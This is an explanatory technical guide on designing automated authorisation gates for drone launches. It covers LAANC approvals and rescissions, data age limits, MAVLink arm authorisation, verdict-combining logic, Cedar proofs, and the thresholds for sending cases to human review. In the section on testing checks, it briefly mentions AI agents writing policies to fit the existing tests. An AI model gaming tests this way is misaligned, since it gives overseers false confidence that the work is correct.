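The 15-minute limit for temporary restrictions applies to LAANC suppliers, not drone operators, but the example's operator can adopt it for the same data. The list is 22 minutes old, so it fails the age check. The gate can fetch a new list before deciding whether to refuse the mission. Suppose it fetches one at 14:00 that is complete and shows no restriction on the route between the planned take-off and landing. Both the age check and the restriction check then pass.

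If the fetch fails, the gate can retry for about a minute and then try another source. The FAA accepts several sources for this data, including a public website, automated data services and Flight Service, which briefs pilots by telephone. The gate should not fall back on the old list, even though it is only seven minutes over the limit. The failed connection and a new restriction may have the same cause, since a wildfire can disable a mobile phone mast and also close the airspace above it.

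For a routine delivery, the gate should then block the mission, report that the data is too old, and check again when the source is back. An urgent mission could go to human review instead. The reviewer can open the official list over another connection, or telephone Flight Service, and enter the answer and the time. This supplies the missing data without waiving the age limit, whereas only clicking "approve" would add no information about the airspace.

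### The gap between approval and take-off

An approval is based on conditions at the time of the check, but the drone takes off later. Its dock has to open, the drone may have to wait for a satellite position, and another drone may be using the landing pad. Programmers call this kind of problem "time of check to time of use". The usual remedy for a mission gate is a validity window, the period during which the drone may use the approval.

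The maximum data ages already imply how long this window can be. If the gate would refuse to approve a launch on a 16-minute-old list, it makes no sense to let an earlier approval permit one. The approval should therefore end when the first of its inputs becomes too old. Suppose the gate completes its checks at 14:00 with these inputs (apart from the 15-minute limit, the times and limits are invented):

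| Input | Time of the data | Maximum age | Usable until |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of temporary restrictions | 14:00 | 15 minutes | 14:15 |
| Wind measured at the dock | 13:52 | 20 minutes | 14:12 |
| Battery charge | 14:00 | 5 minutes | 14:05 |

The approval lasts until 14:05. The gate can easily read the battery again, and if the charge is still sufficient, the approval extends to 14:12. A new wind measurement would extend it further.

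A human review can easily outlast the window. If the reviewer takes 20 minutes to decide about the battery, every input in the table will be too old by the time the answer arrives. The gate should then rerun all the checks on new data and apply the reviewer's decision only to the question they answered. It also has to confirm that the facts behind that decision still hold, since approval of a 78% charge does not cover a charge of 70%.

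A window that is too short causes false blocks. If the dock takes three minutes to open and the approval lasts two, the drone never leaves. It would be better to open the dock first and run the last checks when the drone is ready to go.

### How LAANC withdraws an approval

LAANC approvals last much longer than a few minutes. A supplier can submit a request up to 90 days before the flight, so the facility map or national security restrictions may change in the meantime. Whenever the supplier downloads or accesses an updated dataset, it should review requests and approvals for upcoming flights that the change could affect.

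Version 9.0 added a rule about when an affected approval becomes invalid. Suppose that on 1 June an operator gets approval to fly at 180 ft at noon on 20 June, and on 5 June the ceiling falls from 200 ft to 100 ft. The supplier may treat the approval as invalid as soon as it notices the change, or it may wait until three hours before the start, which is 09:00 on 20 June. The FAA allows the wait because changes are sometimes reversed. If the ceiling goes back to 200 ft on 10 June, the approval can stand and the operator doesn't need to reapply. However, an operator may not learn of the problem until the morning of the flight.

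The three-hour rule does not guarantee that the supplier will notice a late change. If the supplier refreshes its facility map at 01:00 on 20 June and the ceiling changes at 02:00, the next refresh may come as late as 01:00 on 21 June, 13 hours after the flight was due to start. The FAA's system might detect the change first, but under the rules suppliers should not rely on this.

New temporary restrictions create a larger gap. When one conflicts with an existing approval, the supplier may invalidate the approval but doesn't have to, so an operator can hold an approval that LAANC still lists as authorised for airspace that has since closed. This is another reason for the gate to fetch the official list shortly before each launch, regardless of LAANC's response.

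Air traffic staff can also rescind an approval at any time before the flight's start time. The process has several steps:

1. The FAA's system sends the supplier a message.
2. The supplier informs the operator, for instance by email or text message, and includes the approval's reference code.
3. The supplier's app asks the operator to acknowledge the message.
4. The supplier passes the acknowledgement back, so that air traffic staff know that the operator has seen the message and does not intend to fly.

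The FAA calls the acknowledgement "operationally vital". Without it, staff have to allow for a drone that may still appear. Yet the operator has until the planned end of the flight to acknowledge, and could in principle do so after flying. Meanwhile, the supplier must not accept further requests, so the operator cannot apply again and carry on.

With a docked drone, the email about a rescission may go unread while the software launches the drone on the old approval. The gate needs the approval's current status in machine-readable form and should check it just before take-off. Under the FAA's rules for outside companies that exchange LAANC data with a supplier, a company that receives an approval's status must also receive any later change to it.

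Air traffic staff may also telephone the operator, and what they say overrides what LAANC shows. No software check will detect that call, so whoever answers needs a control that cancels the gate's approval at once. A LAANC approval requires the operator to be reachable by telephone throughout the flight, so somebody has to be available to answer.

When LAANC itself is down, operators cannot complete new requests, but existing approvals remain valid unless the supplier or the FAA tells them otherwise. This avoids grounding every approved flight, though an electronic rescission presumably cannot reach them during the outage. A stricter gate could require a recent confirmation of the approval's status and send the mission to human review if it cannot get one.

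### Arming checks on the vehicle

So far nothing physically prevents a drone from flying without approval. The autopilot can prevent this by refusing to arm, or enable the motors. PX4 and ArduPilot both run checks before arming, mostly on the drone itself, for problems such as faulty or uncalibrated sensors and poor position estimates. According to PX4's *Arm, Disarm, Prearm Configuration*, PX4 repeats its checks ten times a second, so a fault that develops while the drone waits can still stop it from arming.

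By default, PX4 also disarms a drone that has not taken off within 10 seconds of arming. This mainly reduces the time people nearby are exposed to live propellers, but it also works as a very short validity window. If an approval allows arming for 60 seconds, the drone must take off within about 70 seconds of the approval or start again.

Operators can change much of this. They can switch off the 10-second timeout and configure some of PX4's conditions for arming. In ArduPilot, one setting selects which checks run. Setting it to 0 removes all of them, and setting it to 4 leaves only the check for a satellite position. ArduPilot's documentation warns users never to disable the checks except for bench testing, but the same page explains how to do it for users who are confident that a failure is not a real problem. Because a drone with every check disabled reports no failures, an operator who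 relies on these checks should have the gate read the settings as well as the results.

### Connecting the gate to the motors

The autopilot's own checks do not cover a forecast or a new flight restriction, so the gate needs its own way to keep the motors from starting. MAVLink defines a service for this, described in *Arm Authorization*. Once an operator turns it on in the autopilot's settings, the drone arms only if an external system permits it. According to the documentation, the service was created to comply with NASA's drone traffic management system and may also be useful to private companies.

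When somebody tries to arm the drone, the autopilot sends a request to the external system, the authoriser. The authoriser gathers the information it needs from the drone and from other sources, such as a weather service. It can then accept the request and state for how many seconds the authorisation is valid, reject it temporarily, or deny it. It gives a reason whenever it rejects or denies a request. MAVSDK, a programming library for MAVLink, has functions for these answers, so a gate's developer does not have to build the messages by hand.

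MAVLink's three answers do not match the three results of an authorisation gate exactly. In MAVLink's general definitions, a temporary rejection means that waiting should be enough to fix the problem, whereas a denial means that the same request will fail again. A gate could translate its results as follows:

| Gate's result | Answer to the drone |
|---|---|
| Go | Accepted, with the validity window in seconds |
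| Blocked, because the restriction list is too old or the wind too strong | Temporarily rejected |
| Blocked, because the route crosses a closed area | Denied |
| Human review | Temporarily rejected, until the reviewer decides |

If a request needs human review, it is safer to reject it, complete the review and have the drone ask again. MAVLink's documentation advises against leaving the request open when the authoriser needs a lot of time, because the drone could arm unexpectedly once the reviewer approves it, perhaps while somebody is changing its battery.

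The official list has six denial reasons: bad weather, another vehicle using the mission's airspace, an invalid waypoint, a timeout in the authoriser, a general code with no specific reason, and a code indicating that the authoriser will send the explanation as text. There is no specific code for a closed area, low battery charge or data that is too old. A gate that blocks the example mission because its list is 22 minutes old would have to use the general code or send text, and it should keep a more exact reason in its own records.

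MAVLink's documentation is also inconsistent about which field holds the reason. The page on arm authorisation puts the reason in the first result field and extra details, such as the number of the waypoint concerned, in the second. The definition of the reason codes puts the reason in the second field. Suppose a gate follows the page and reports that another vehicle is using the airspace at waypoint 5. A ground station that follows the definition will read the 5 as the reason code for bad weather. The drone stays on the ground either way, but its operator gets the wrong reason and waits for the weather to improve.

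A more serious limitation is that the acceptance message gives the approval's duration in seconds but does not identify the mission. If somebody loads a different route during that time, the approval still appears to hold. The authoriser should therefore read the plan from the drone before answering, and the operator should prevent changes to the plan until take-off.

When an external system withholds authorisation, ArduPilot displays the message "Auxiliary authorisation refused" and does not arm. It supports up to three such systems. If there are more than three, or too little memory to handle them, it reports an error and does not arm.

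There is little public evidence of how well external authorisation works in practice. In a PX4 forum post, *Arm authorization*, one user describes connecting a small Linux computer to an autopilot as the authoriser, with a five-second timeout. The two exchanged messages, but the first attempt to arm after a restart failed. A false block like this is better than a false approval, but an operator with an urgent flight might respond by turning the service off.

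### Binding and advisory gates

A gate is binding if the drone cannot start without its approval, and advisory if a person or another program can ignore it. LAANC is advisory because neither the supplier nor the air traffic staff can stop the motors, although the law requires the permission LAANC grants. If an operator ignores a notice that an approval has become invalid, the approval runs to its planned end. LAANC then lists it as "complete", the same status it gives an ordinary flight.

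An advisory gate suits a pilot beside the drone, who may have information that the software lacks, but it offers little protection for an unattended launch. A binding gate provides that protection, but if the authoriser's server or network connection fails, the whole fleet stays on the ground, including any drone needed for a search. An operator can reduce this risk with a second authoriser that applies the same rules at the dock, though it will also need recent data.

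Someone with enough access can bypass even a binding gate. The setting that turns on MAVLink's service can also turn it off, and ArduPilot's *Arming and Disarming* documents a command option that arms the vehicle regardless of its safety checks. This option has legitimate uses, such as testing, but staff under pressure to get flights out should not control it. The operator can restrict the option and the relevant settings to one or two people who are not involved in the daily schedule, and have the gate refuse further missions if a setting has changed without their approval.

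## How separate checks are combined into one decision

The example mission now has four verdicts. The weather check, the airspace check and the check on the refreshed restriction list have all returned go. The power check has returned review, because the battery's estimated charge is too close to the required 75%. A simple and cautious combining rule is:

```
if any verdict is "blocked":
    result = blocked
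else if any verdict is "review" or "unknown":
    result = human review
else:
    result = go
```

No check has blocked the example mission, but one has returned review, so the result is human review even though three checks passed. If the reviewer accepts the battery charge, the power verdict changes to go, and the gate returns go as long as the other checks still pass. A reviewer cannot change a blocked verdict, which is how the gate enforces a hard limit.

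For two checks, A and B, the rule gives these results:

| | B: go | B: review or unknown | B: blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: go** | go | human review | blocked |
| **A: review or unknown** | human review | human review | blocked |
| **A: blocked** | blocked | blocked | blocked |

The combined decision is the worst verdict that any check returns. Go is the best verdict, human review is in the middle, and blocked is the worst.

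Review and unknown verdicts lead to the same result, but the reviewer has to judge a known value after a review verdict and find a missing one after an unknown verdict. The gate should therefore show which verdict was returned. An operator can also set a stricter rule under which an unknown verdict blocks routine missions.

The last line of the rule is its weak point, because it makes go the default. If the file that lists the checks fails to load, no check runs, no verdict is blocked or unknown, and the mission starts. The same happens if a check crashes without returning a verdict. A safer version makes human review the default:

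```
if any verdict is "blocked":
    result = blocked
else if every required check returned "go":
    result = go
else:
    result = human review
```

This gives the same table, except that a crashed check now leads to human review. In most programming languages, testing whether every item in a list meets a condition returns true if the list is empty, so the gate must also be prevented from running when its list of required checks is empty.

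### Three-valued logic

The table above is the "and" of the mathematician Stephen Kleene's three-valued logic, in which a statement can be true, false or unknown. "A and B" is false if either part is false, even if the other is unknown, because resolving the unknown part cannot make the whole statement true. It is true only if both parts are true, and otherwise it is unknown. Replacing true, false and unknown with go, blocked and human review gives the gate's table.

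Kleene also described a weaker "and", in which one unknown part makes the whole statement unknown. The two versions give a gate different results when one check blocks and another has no data. If the gusts are over the limit and the temperature sensor has failed, the weaker version sends the mission to a reviewer, although no temperature reading could make the flight acceptable. The stronger version blocks the mission and saves the reviewer's time.

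The weaker version is sometimes safer, however. *PTaCL* (Crampton and Morisset, 2011) uses it in a language for access control, which governs who may open a file or use a service. The language applies it when checking whether a rule covers a request. A false result there means that the rule does not apply, which may let the request through, and Crampton and Morisset did not want that result to hide a missing item. A gate designer therefore has to check what "false" leads to before choosing between the two versions.

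Treating every unknown as false and keeping ordinary logic fails when a rule contains the word "not". Suppose the airspace check passes if a military zone is not active. If there is no data about the zone, "active" counts as false, so "not active" counts as true and the check passes. Kleene's logic avoids this because the opposite of unknown is still unknown.

*Learning Attribute-Based and Relationship-Based Access Control Policies with Unknown Values* (2020) points out that the database language SQL uses three-valued logic for missing values for similar reasons. But an SQL query returns only the rows for which its condition is true. If a gate queries its database for restrictions that end after take-off, it misses any restriction with no recorded end time, such as one that lasts until further notice, and can then approve a route through closed airspace.

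### When missing data improves the result

Under the basic rule, a mission that would be blocked with complete data may be approved if some data is missing. For example, gusts of 14 m/s exceed the 12 m/s limit and block the flight. If somebody unplugs the wind sensor, the wind check returns "unknown" and the mission goes to a reviewer, who may approve it.

Crampton and Morisset identified the same problem in access control and called it an attribute-hiding attack. In their example, a company lets its staff read confidential files unless they also work for a competitor. Someone with both jobs can get access by leaving the second one out of the request. *Towards A Generic Formal Framework for Access Control Systems* (2012) calls a policy monotonic if removing information from a request never leads to a more favourable decision. By that definition, the basic combining rule is not monotonic.

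A gate can close this loophole by requiring the reviewer to supply the missing value, as with the old restriction list, instead of letting them approve the mission without it. The check then runs on that value. If the reviewer enters 14 m/s from a handheld wind meter, the gate blocks the mission, just as it would if the sensor were working.

This works only if the gate can detect that something is missing. Under PTaCL, the software may treat a missing item as an ordinary non-match only if the rule's author has marked that item as optional. Requiring every input by default is good practice for gates too, but it does not detect a partly downloaded restriction list. Detecting that still requires checking the record count.

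### Combining rules in access control

Access-control designers have been combining verdicts for decades, and they have standardised several ways to do it. The best-known standard is XACML (eXtensible Access Control Markup Language), published by the industry body OASIS. In version 3.0 of the standard, OASIS (2013) gives each rule four possible outcomes: Permit, Deny, NotApplicable, and Indeterminate, which signals an error such as a missing value. The author of a policy then picks a combining algorithm:

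- Deny-overrides returns Deny if any rule does.
- Permit-overrides returns Permit if any rule does.
- First-applicable goes through the rules in order and stops at the first one that applies or fails.
- Deny-unless-permit returns Permit if any rule does, and otherwise Deny.
- Permit-unless-deny returns Deny if any rule does, and otherwise Permit.

The table applies them to three condition checks, in the order weather, airspace, power. A pass counts as Permit, a block as Deny and an unknown as Indeterminate.

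| Algorithm | Power unknown, others pass | Airspace closed, others pass | All three unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deny-overrides | Indeterminate | Deny | Indeterminate |
| Permit-overrides | Permit | Permit | Indeterminate |
| First-applicable | Permit | Permit | Indeterminate |
| Deny-unless-permit | Permit | Permit | Deny |
| Permit-unless-deny | Permit | Deny | Permit |

Only deny-overrides agrees with the gate's rule in all three cases, provided that the operator sends Indeterminate to a person. Deny-unless-permit, despite its cautious name, would let a drone launch into closed airspace if the weather check passed. OASIS recommends it for the top level of a policy because it always gives a definite answer. In access control, a single Permit is often sufficient, for instance when a rule lets nurses read patient files, but a pass from the weather check only means that the weather is no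 obstacle.

The other algorithms are useful inside a single check. A check that needs one free emergency landing site out of two can use permit-overrides. First-applicable handles exceptions well, as in this check on temporary flight restrictions:

1. If the operator has specific permission to enter the restriction, pass.
2. If the route overlaps the restriction, block.
3. Otherwise, pass.

If the designer put the same three lines at the top level of the gate, an operator with permission to enter the restricted area would also skip the wind check.

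Where the gate has a single "unknown", XACML records whether a rule that failed to evaluate could have returned Deny, Permit or either. Suppose either of two databases can confirm an operator's permit, and one is offline while the other confirms it. Under deny-overrides the result is still Permit, because the failed lookup could only have returned Permit. If a wind check also cannot be completed, the combined result is Indeterminate, because that check could have returned Deny.

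An older form of deny-overrides, used to combine whole policies, turned every Indeterminate into Deny. This fails closed, but the program receiving the answer cannot distinguish an error from a refusal, so nothing prompts it to request the missing value. OASIS replaced this form in XACML 3.0. The draft of XACML's successor, OASIS's *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), drops the older forms. It keeps the five algorithms in the table and lets users define their own, so a gate with three results could use ACAL.

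How the designer writes the rule down also matters. Ramli, Nielson and Nielson write in *The Logic of XACML* that defining XACML in English paragraphs leads to misinterpretation and ambiguity, so they define it mathematically. In the 2013 XACML standard, the combining algorithms are defined by binding pseudocode, and the English description is not binding. An operator could likewise make the truth table the official version of the rule, rather than the manual's summary of it.

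### Risk scores

A risk score instead assigns points to each condition, and the gate compares the total with cut-offs. Air ambulance operators use similar risk worksheets. In an invented example, each condition scores from 0 (ideal) to 10 (very bad). A total of up to 12 means go, 13 to 24 means human review, and 25 or more means blocked.

| Condition | Mission A | Points | Mission B | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
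| Gusts (limit 12 m/s) | 18 m/s | 10 | 9.5 m/s | 5 |
| Battery charge beyond the requirement | 20% | 0 | 5% | 5 |
| Temperature (limit 0 °C) | 18 °C | 0 | 3 °C | 4 |
| Light | midday | 0 | dusk | 4 |
| Distance to an emergency landing site | 0.5 km | 1 | 3 km | 4 |
| **Total** | | **11** | | **22** |

Mission A scores high enough for approval in gusts 50% above the limit because everything else about the flight is nearly ideal. A full battery and a sunny day do not make the drone controllable in that wind, and checking each condition against its own limit would block the mission.

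The score does better with mission B, which it sends to human review. That seems right, because the cold reduces the battery's capacity, the wind uses more of what is left, and if the charge runs low the drone has to fly 3 km in fading light to land. Separate checks would approve the flight because every value is within its limit.

The designer could fix the score by giving 25 points to any gust above 12 m/s. This works as long as no condition can earn negative points, but the rule then acts as a hard limit and would be easier to read if written as one. Averaging the points makes the problem worse. Mission A averages 2.2, and adding five more conditions that each score 0 would halve the average to 1.1 without any change in the wind.

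Missing data is also a problem for scores, because a condition with no data adds no points and so looks ideal. In the draft ACAL standard, the sum of an empty list is zero, which would mean a perfect flight in this score. The average of an empty list is Indeterminate unless the policy author supplies a default. A gate that adds up points should first confirm that it has a value for every condition.

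The two methods work well together if the score is one more check that can return go or review but can never cancel a block. The combining rule stays the same. The wind check blocks mission A, and the score sends mission B to review. In ACAL, an author could write the score as one rule alongside the others, under deny-overrides.

Where the interaction between conditions is well understood, a calculation is better than a points score. Wind and cold both affect the battery, and an energy calculation can include both and give a result in units that anyone can check against a real flight. Assigning four points for dusk is a matter of judgement. Scores are most useful for combinations of conditions that nobody knows how to calculate.

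### How false blocks add up

When any check can block a mission, the gate wrongly blocks every safe mission that at least one check wrongly blocks. If each check wrongly blocks 2% of safe missions and these errors are independent, a safe mission passes ten checks with a probability of 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.82. A gate with ten checks therefore wrongly blocks about 18% of safe missions.

| Number of checks | Safe missions wrongly blocked |
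|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 5 | 10% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 20 | 33% |
| 50 | 64% |

To keep the share of safe missions wrongly judged by at least one of ten checks at 2%, each check may be wrong about only 0.2% of them if the errors never overlap. If each check is instead wrong about 2%, the total is 2% when all ten fail on the same missions and 20% when no two fail on the same mission. The errors may not be independent, so an operator who knows only the separate error rates cannot tell where in that range the total lies.

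Sending these missions to a reviewer instead of blocking them shifts the burden of false alarms to the reviewer. At thirty launches an hour, 18% comes to five or six unnecessary reviews. Each new check should therefore catch enough real hazards to justify the safe flights it will stop.

### Checks that miss the same hazard

Adding checks does much less to prevent false gos. Suppose only one check tests for icing, and it misses 5% of icy days. Nine more checks on the battery, the airspace and the paperwork would make the gate look more thorough, but it would still miss 5% of icy days because none of the new checks can detect ice.

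A second check on the same hazard does help, and the amount depends on how the gate combines the two. Take wind sensors that each miss 5% of dangerous winds and raise a false alarm in 2% of safe ones. If their errors are independent, the results are:

| Arrangement | Dangerous winds missed | Safe winds wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 5% | 2% |
| Two sensors, either can block | 0.25% | 4% |
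| Two sensors, both must agree to block | 9.8% | 0.04% |
| Three sensors, majority decides | 0.7% | 0.1% |

A majority vote among three sensors measuring the same hazard reduces both false alarms and missed hazards, so it is a good way to decide a single check. Voting across different hazards would be a mistake, because a majority of the weather, airspace and power checks would approve a flight into closed airspace on a calm day with a full battery.

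All these figures assume that the checks are independent, but checks that share a data feed are not. Suppose each check misses 5% of dangerous winds, 4% because of errors in a feed that both checks use and 1% because of its own faults. When the feed is wrong, both checks miss the danger, so the pair misses about 4% of dangerous winds, 16 times the 0.25% in the table.

In the example mission, a single forecast can supply both the gusts for the weather check and the mean wind for the power calculation. If that forecast is far too low, the drone passes both checks and then meets gusts it cannot handle and a mean wind that takes more power than it has. A wrong clock can likewise cause errors in every age check and the airspace schedule at once. A designer can find these links by listing the inputs of each check and looking for any that appear more than once. A second source helps only if it is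 independent of the first, so adding a second weather app does not help if both apps resell the same forecast.

A feed that stops is less dangerous but more disruptive. Every check that uses it returns unknown for every drone in the fleet at once, so the reviewers receive dozens of cases with the same cause. It would be better for the gate to report the failure once and hold the missions until the feed is back.

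### Four properties of a sound rule set

A designer can find some mistakes without any flight data, by testing whether the rules have certain general properties.

- **The same input always gives the same result.** This can fail if checks read live values while the gate is running. If a restriction begins at 14:00 and one check reads the clock just before the hour and another just after, the result depends on the computer's speed. OASIS requires the current time to keep one value throughout an evaluation, however long the evaluation takes. A gate should fix all its inputs in the same way before the first check runs.
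- **Every input gets a result.** No combination of values may fall between the rules or keep the program running forever.
- **The order of the checks does not matter.** The worst of several verdicts is the same in any order. The explanation may still vary, though. Deny-overrides can stop at the first Deny, so OASIS warns that the notices accompanying the decision may differ from run to run. A gate that runs every check before combining them can give the operator all the reasons at once.
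- **Worse conditions never improve the result.** If a mission is blocked at 13 m/s, it must also be blocked at 14.

A small coding error can authorise a mission that should go to human review. Suppose the wind rule is "go up to 10 m/s, review between 10 and 12, blocked above 12", but the code for "between" excludes 12. Gusts of exactly 12 m/s then match no rule. If the program starts with go and changes it only when a rule matches, 11.9 m/s gives review and 12 m/s gives go. Tests at 9, 11 and 14 m/s would all pass despite the error.

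The combining rule is small enough to test completely. Each check has four possible verdicts, so ten checks have 4¹⁰ combinations, a little over a million, which a computer can try within seconds. If every check has the fourth property, the gate has it too, because making one verdict worse can never improve the worst verdict. The designer can therefore examine the checks for this property one at a time.

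The checks themselves are harder to test because they take numbers as inputs. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026), which introduces formal verification for the policy language CEL, warns that tests may not cover the infinite set of possible inputs, particularly when AI agents write policies to fit the existing tests. A human programmer who tests the wind check at only three speeds can also miss errors at other speeds. A mathematical proof solves this problem by covering all inputs.

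### Proofs about Cedar

The most thoroughly documented proofs of this kind concern Cedar, an open-source access-control language from Amazon Web Services. A Cedar policy either permits or forbids something. Cedar allows a request if at least one permit policy matches it and no forbid policy does.

Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024), in *How We Built Cedar*, describe seven properties that they proved with Lean, a programming language that also checks mathematical proofs. Several are close to what a gate needs. A matching forbid policy always wins, a request that no policy permits is denied, the order of the policies does not matter, and the program always finishes. The other proofs show that every approval comes from some permit policy, that Cedar can safely skip irrelevant policies, and that a policy will not cause a type error if it has been accepted by the validator, a tool that looks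 for mistakes in policies before they are used.

The proofs apply to a simplified model of Cedar, about a tenth as long as the production code. To check that the production code behaves like the model, the team generates millions of random requests and policies and compares the answers the two give, running each kind of test for six hours a day. Writing the proofs exposed four bugs in the validator, including one that could make it run forever, and the random testing exposed 21 more in various parts of the software.

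Those 21 bugs all came from tests of how Cedar evaluates a policy's conditions, reads and formats its text, and validates it, and none came from the test of how it combines several policies. If gates are similar, the combining rule is the easy part, and testers should spend most of their time on the checks and the code that reads their data. The team also found that purely random inputs mostly test the error handling, so it generates requests that fit the policies. Someone testing a gate would similarly want many missions with values close to the limits.

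According to Cedar's *How Cedar authorization works*, the software skips any policy that causes an error, and this behaviour would be dangerous in a gate. Suppose a policy forbids launch when gusts exceed 12 m/s, but the gust value is missing. The policy causes an error and is skipped, so Cedar allows the mission if another policy permits it. The designers chose this because adding one faulty policy to 100 working ones might otherwise make an application deny every request. That is a reasonable concern for a website, where it would lock out every user, but a gate should not allow a mission when a policy that could forbid it has failed. The source code of Cedar 4.11.0 still offers no other way to handle errors.

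A gate built on Cedar can work around this by treating any error as an unknown verdict, since Cedar's answer lists the policies that caused errors. The policy's author can also write it in a fail-closed form, such as "forbid launch unless a gust value is present and is at most 12".

### Proofs about an operator's own rules

The proofs about Cedar show that the language works as intended, but an operator can still write bad policies in it. To help find these, AWS has built tools that convert a set of policies into a formula and pass it to a solver, a program that searches for values that make the formula true. According to AWS, if the solver shows that no request can break a property, the property holds for all possible scenarios. If a request can break it, the tool returns that request as a counterexample.

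*Cedar* (2024) gives an example of checking whether rewritten policies for a to-do list application are equivalent to the old ones. The analysis finds that an intern who could view their own lists under the old policies cannot do so under the new ones. The new policy was too broad, and adding one condition fixes it.

Torlak (2026), in *SymCert*, proved that five such analyses are correct, on the assumption that the solver itself is. Cedar can only allow or deny, so a gate with three results would need two sets of policies, one with the hard limits and a stricter one for automatic approval. A mission that fails the hard limits is blocked, one that passes both sets is a go, and any other goes to human review. The five analyses would then be useful as follows:

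| Analysis | Possible use in a gate |
|---|---|
| Does the set deny everything? | Find limits that no mission can meet |
| Does the set allow everything? | Find a gate that never blocks |
| Does one set allow everything that another allows? | Confirm that every automatic approval is within the hard limits |
| Do two sets allow exactly the same requests? | Confirm that tidying up the rules has changed nothing |
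| Do two sets never allow the same request? | Confirm that separate rules for day and night flights do not overlap |

The third analysis is also useful when an operator revises the limits. If the old limits allow everything the new limits allow, the revision has not loosened anything.

Torlak ran a demonstration tool on eight example applications published by Cedar's developers. The tool found potential mistakes in three, such as a policy that made another redundant. A typical query took less than a tenth of a second, so an operator could run the analyses after every rule change.

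A solver can only prove things about what the policies contain. The version of the language described in *Cedar* can add, subtract and compare whole numbers and multiply them by constants, but it has no division, so an author cannot write the wind formula for the battery in it. A separate program would have to calculate the required charge and pass it to the policy. The proof would cover the comparison of 78% with 75%, but not the calculation that produced the 75%. The operator would have to test that calculation against real flights.

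## Which cases are sent to a person

Under the combining rule, a mission goes to a person when no check has blocked it but at least one required check has not returned go. The designer controls how often this happens by deciding what makes a check return review. The usual triggers are:

| Trigger | Example | What a reviewer can add |
|---|---|---|
| A value inside the review band | Gusts of 11 m/s, where the band runs from 10 to 12 | Knowledge that a wood shelters most of the route |
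| Conflicting sources | The dock's wind sensor reads 0 m/s while the forecast gives gusts of 9 m/s | A look through the dock's camera to see whether the sensor has jammed |
| Missing data | The restriction list is unavailable and the flight is urgent | A telephone call to Flight Service |
| A situation no rule covers | An official notice contains free text that the program cannot interpret | A reading of the notice |
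| High consequence | Every check passes, but the route crosses a crowded festival | A judgement on whether the delivery is worth the risk |

In the conflicting-sources example, both wind values are below the 12 m/s limit, so a gate that only compares each value with the limit passes the mission. To catch the jammed sensor, the gate needs another check that returns review when the two values are too far apart.

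The gate can detect a situation that no rule covers only if its input contains something unfamiliar, such as a drone model missing from its database. A new crane beside the landing pad does not change the data, so the gate approves the flight as usual. Anyone who sees the crane needs a way to stop the launch, perhaps a telephone number posted on the dock.

### Cases that do not need a person

A review is useful if the reviewer has information the gate lacks, can get that information, or has the authority to accept a risk. Many cases meet none of these conditions. If the restriction list is too old, the gate should fetch a new one. If the battery is low and the drone is on its charger, the drone should keep charging. If the route crosses a closed area, the gate should refuse the request and leave the planner to find another route. Sending such cases to a person delays the mission and distracts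 the reviewer from cases that need review.

Automatic retries are risky when the measured value fluctuates. Suppose gusts are mostly above the limit, but one reading in ten falls below it. If the readings are independent, a gate that retries after every failure has an 88% chance of getting at least one passing reading in 20 attempts. It would launch the drone at the first passing reading, even though gusts are still mostly above the limit. For wind, a retry should pass only if the readings have stayed within the limit for some time, such as ten minutes. Fetching a restriction list again does not carry this risk, because a complete new list is better information.

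### Choosing the cheapest option

Decision theory offers a way to choose the width of the review band. A program that classifies inputs may have a *reject option*, which lets it leave an input unclassified for someone else to decide. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes the best rule for using this option, and *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) still treats Chow's rule as optimal.

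For a gate, let p be the chance that the mission is unsafe, given everything the gate knows. Each result then has an expected cost:

- go: p × the cost of a false go
- blocked: (1 − p) × the cost of a false block
- human review: the cost of a review

The rule is to choose the cheapest. With invented costs of 100,000 for a false go, 200 for a false block and 20 for a review, the results are:

| p | Cost of go | Cost of blocking | Cost of review | Cheapest |
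|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 10 | 200 | 20 | go |
| 0.001 | 100 | 200 | 20 | review |
| 0.5 | 50,000 | 100 | 20 | review |
| 0.95 | 95,000 | 10 | 20 | blocked |

Approving a mission costs less than a review when p is below 20 ÷ 100,000, or 0.0002. Blocking it costs less than a review when (1 − p) × 200 is less than 20, or p is above 0.9. The gate sends missions between these two thresholds to a person. If a review costs 150 instead of 20, the range for review narrows to 0.0015–0.25, so the gate would approve the mission in the second row and block the one in the third. The range disappears when a review costs about 200.

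FAA figures suggest that 150 may be closer to the truth than 20, at least for a formal review by a public authority. The FAA reviews some airspace requests by hand through a web portal called DroneZone. It expects to spend $4.675 million on staff for about 43,100 DroneZone requests in the 2026 fiscal year, or about $108 per request, according to *Supporting Statement A*, its justification for collecting this data. The applicant's half-hour, at the FAA's figure of $45.99 an hour, adds $23. A company's own reviewer, looking at one battery reading on a screen, would presumably cost much less.

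Urgency also changes the thresholds. Suppose a drone is searching for a missing person, so that a false block costs 20,000 and the delay raises the cost of a review to 1,000. The gate should then approve the mission below p = 0.01 and block it above 0.95. It accepts 50 times as much risk without a review because a review now costs 50 times as much.

When a crash would be very expensive, even a small risk justifies a review. If a crash over a festival would cost 10 million and a review costs 20, the gate may approve the flight by itself only when p is below 0.000002. No operator could show that its checks are that reliable, so sending every such flight to a person is simpler.

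### What the calculation assumes

The calculation assumes that the reviewer is always right. If the reviewer approves 1% of the unsafe missions they see, each review has an extra expected cost of p × 1,000. With the original costs, this hardly changes the threshold for go, but the threshold for blocking falls from 0.9 to 0.15. If the reviewer approves 10% of unsafe missions, the blocking threshold falls to about 0.018. A designer who overestimates reviewers' accuracy will therefore send them many missions that the gate should have blocked.

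It also assumes that p is known. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that Chow's rule requires exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice, and that the costs are usually unknown too. It proposes limiting the share of cases the program may reject instead. An operator could do something similar by setting the band so that reviewers receive only as many missions as they can handle. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) finds that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for the different classes.

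However, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) explains, it is enough to know whether p is above or below the threshold. That is easier than finding the exact value of p, but still hard when the threshold is 0.0002. An operator would need about 15,000 launches with no unsafe ones to be 95% confident that the rate of unsafe launches is below that figure.

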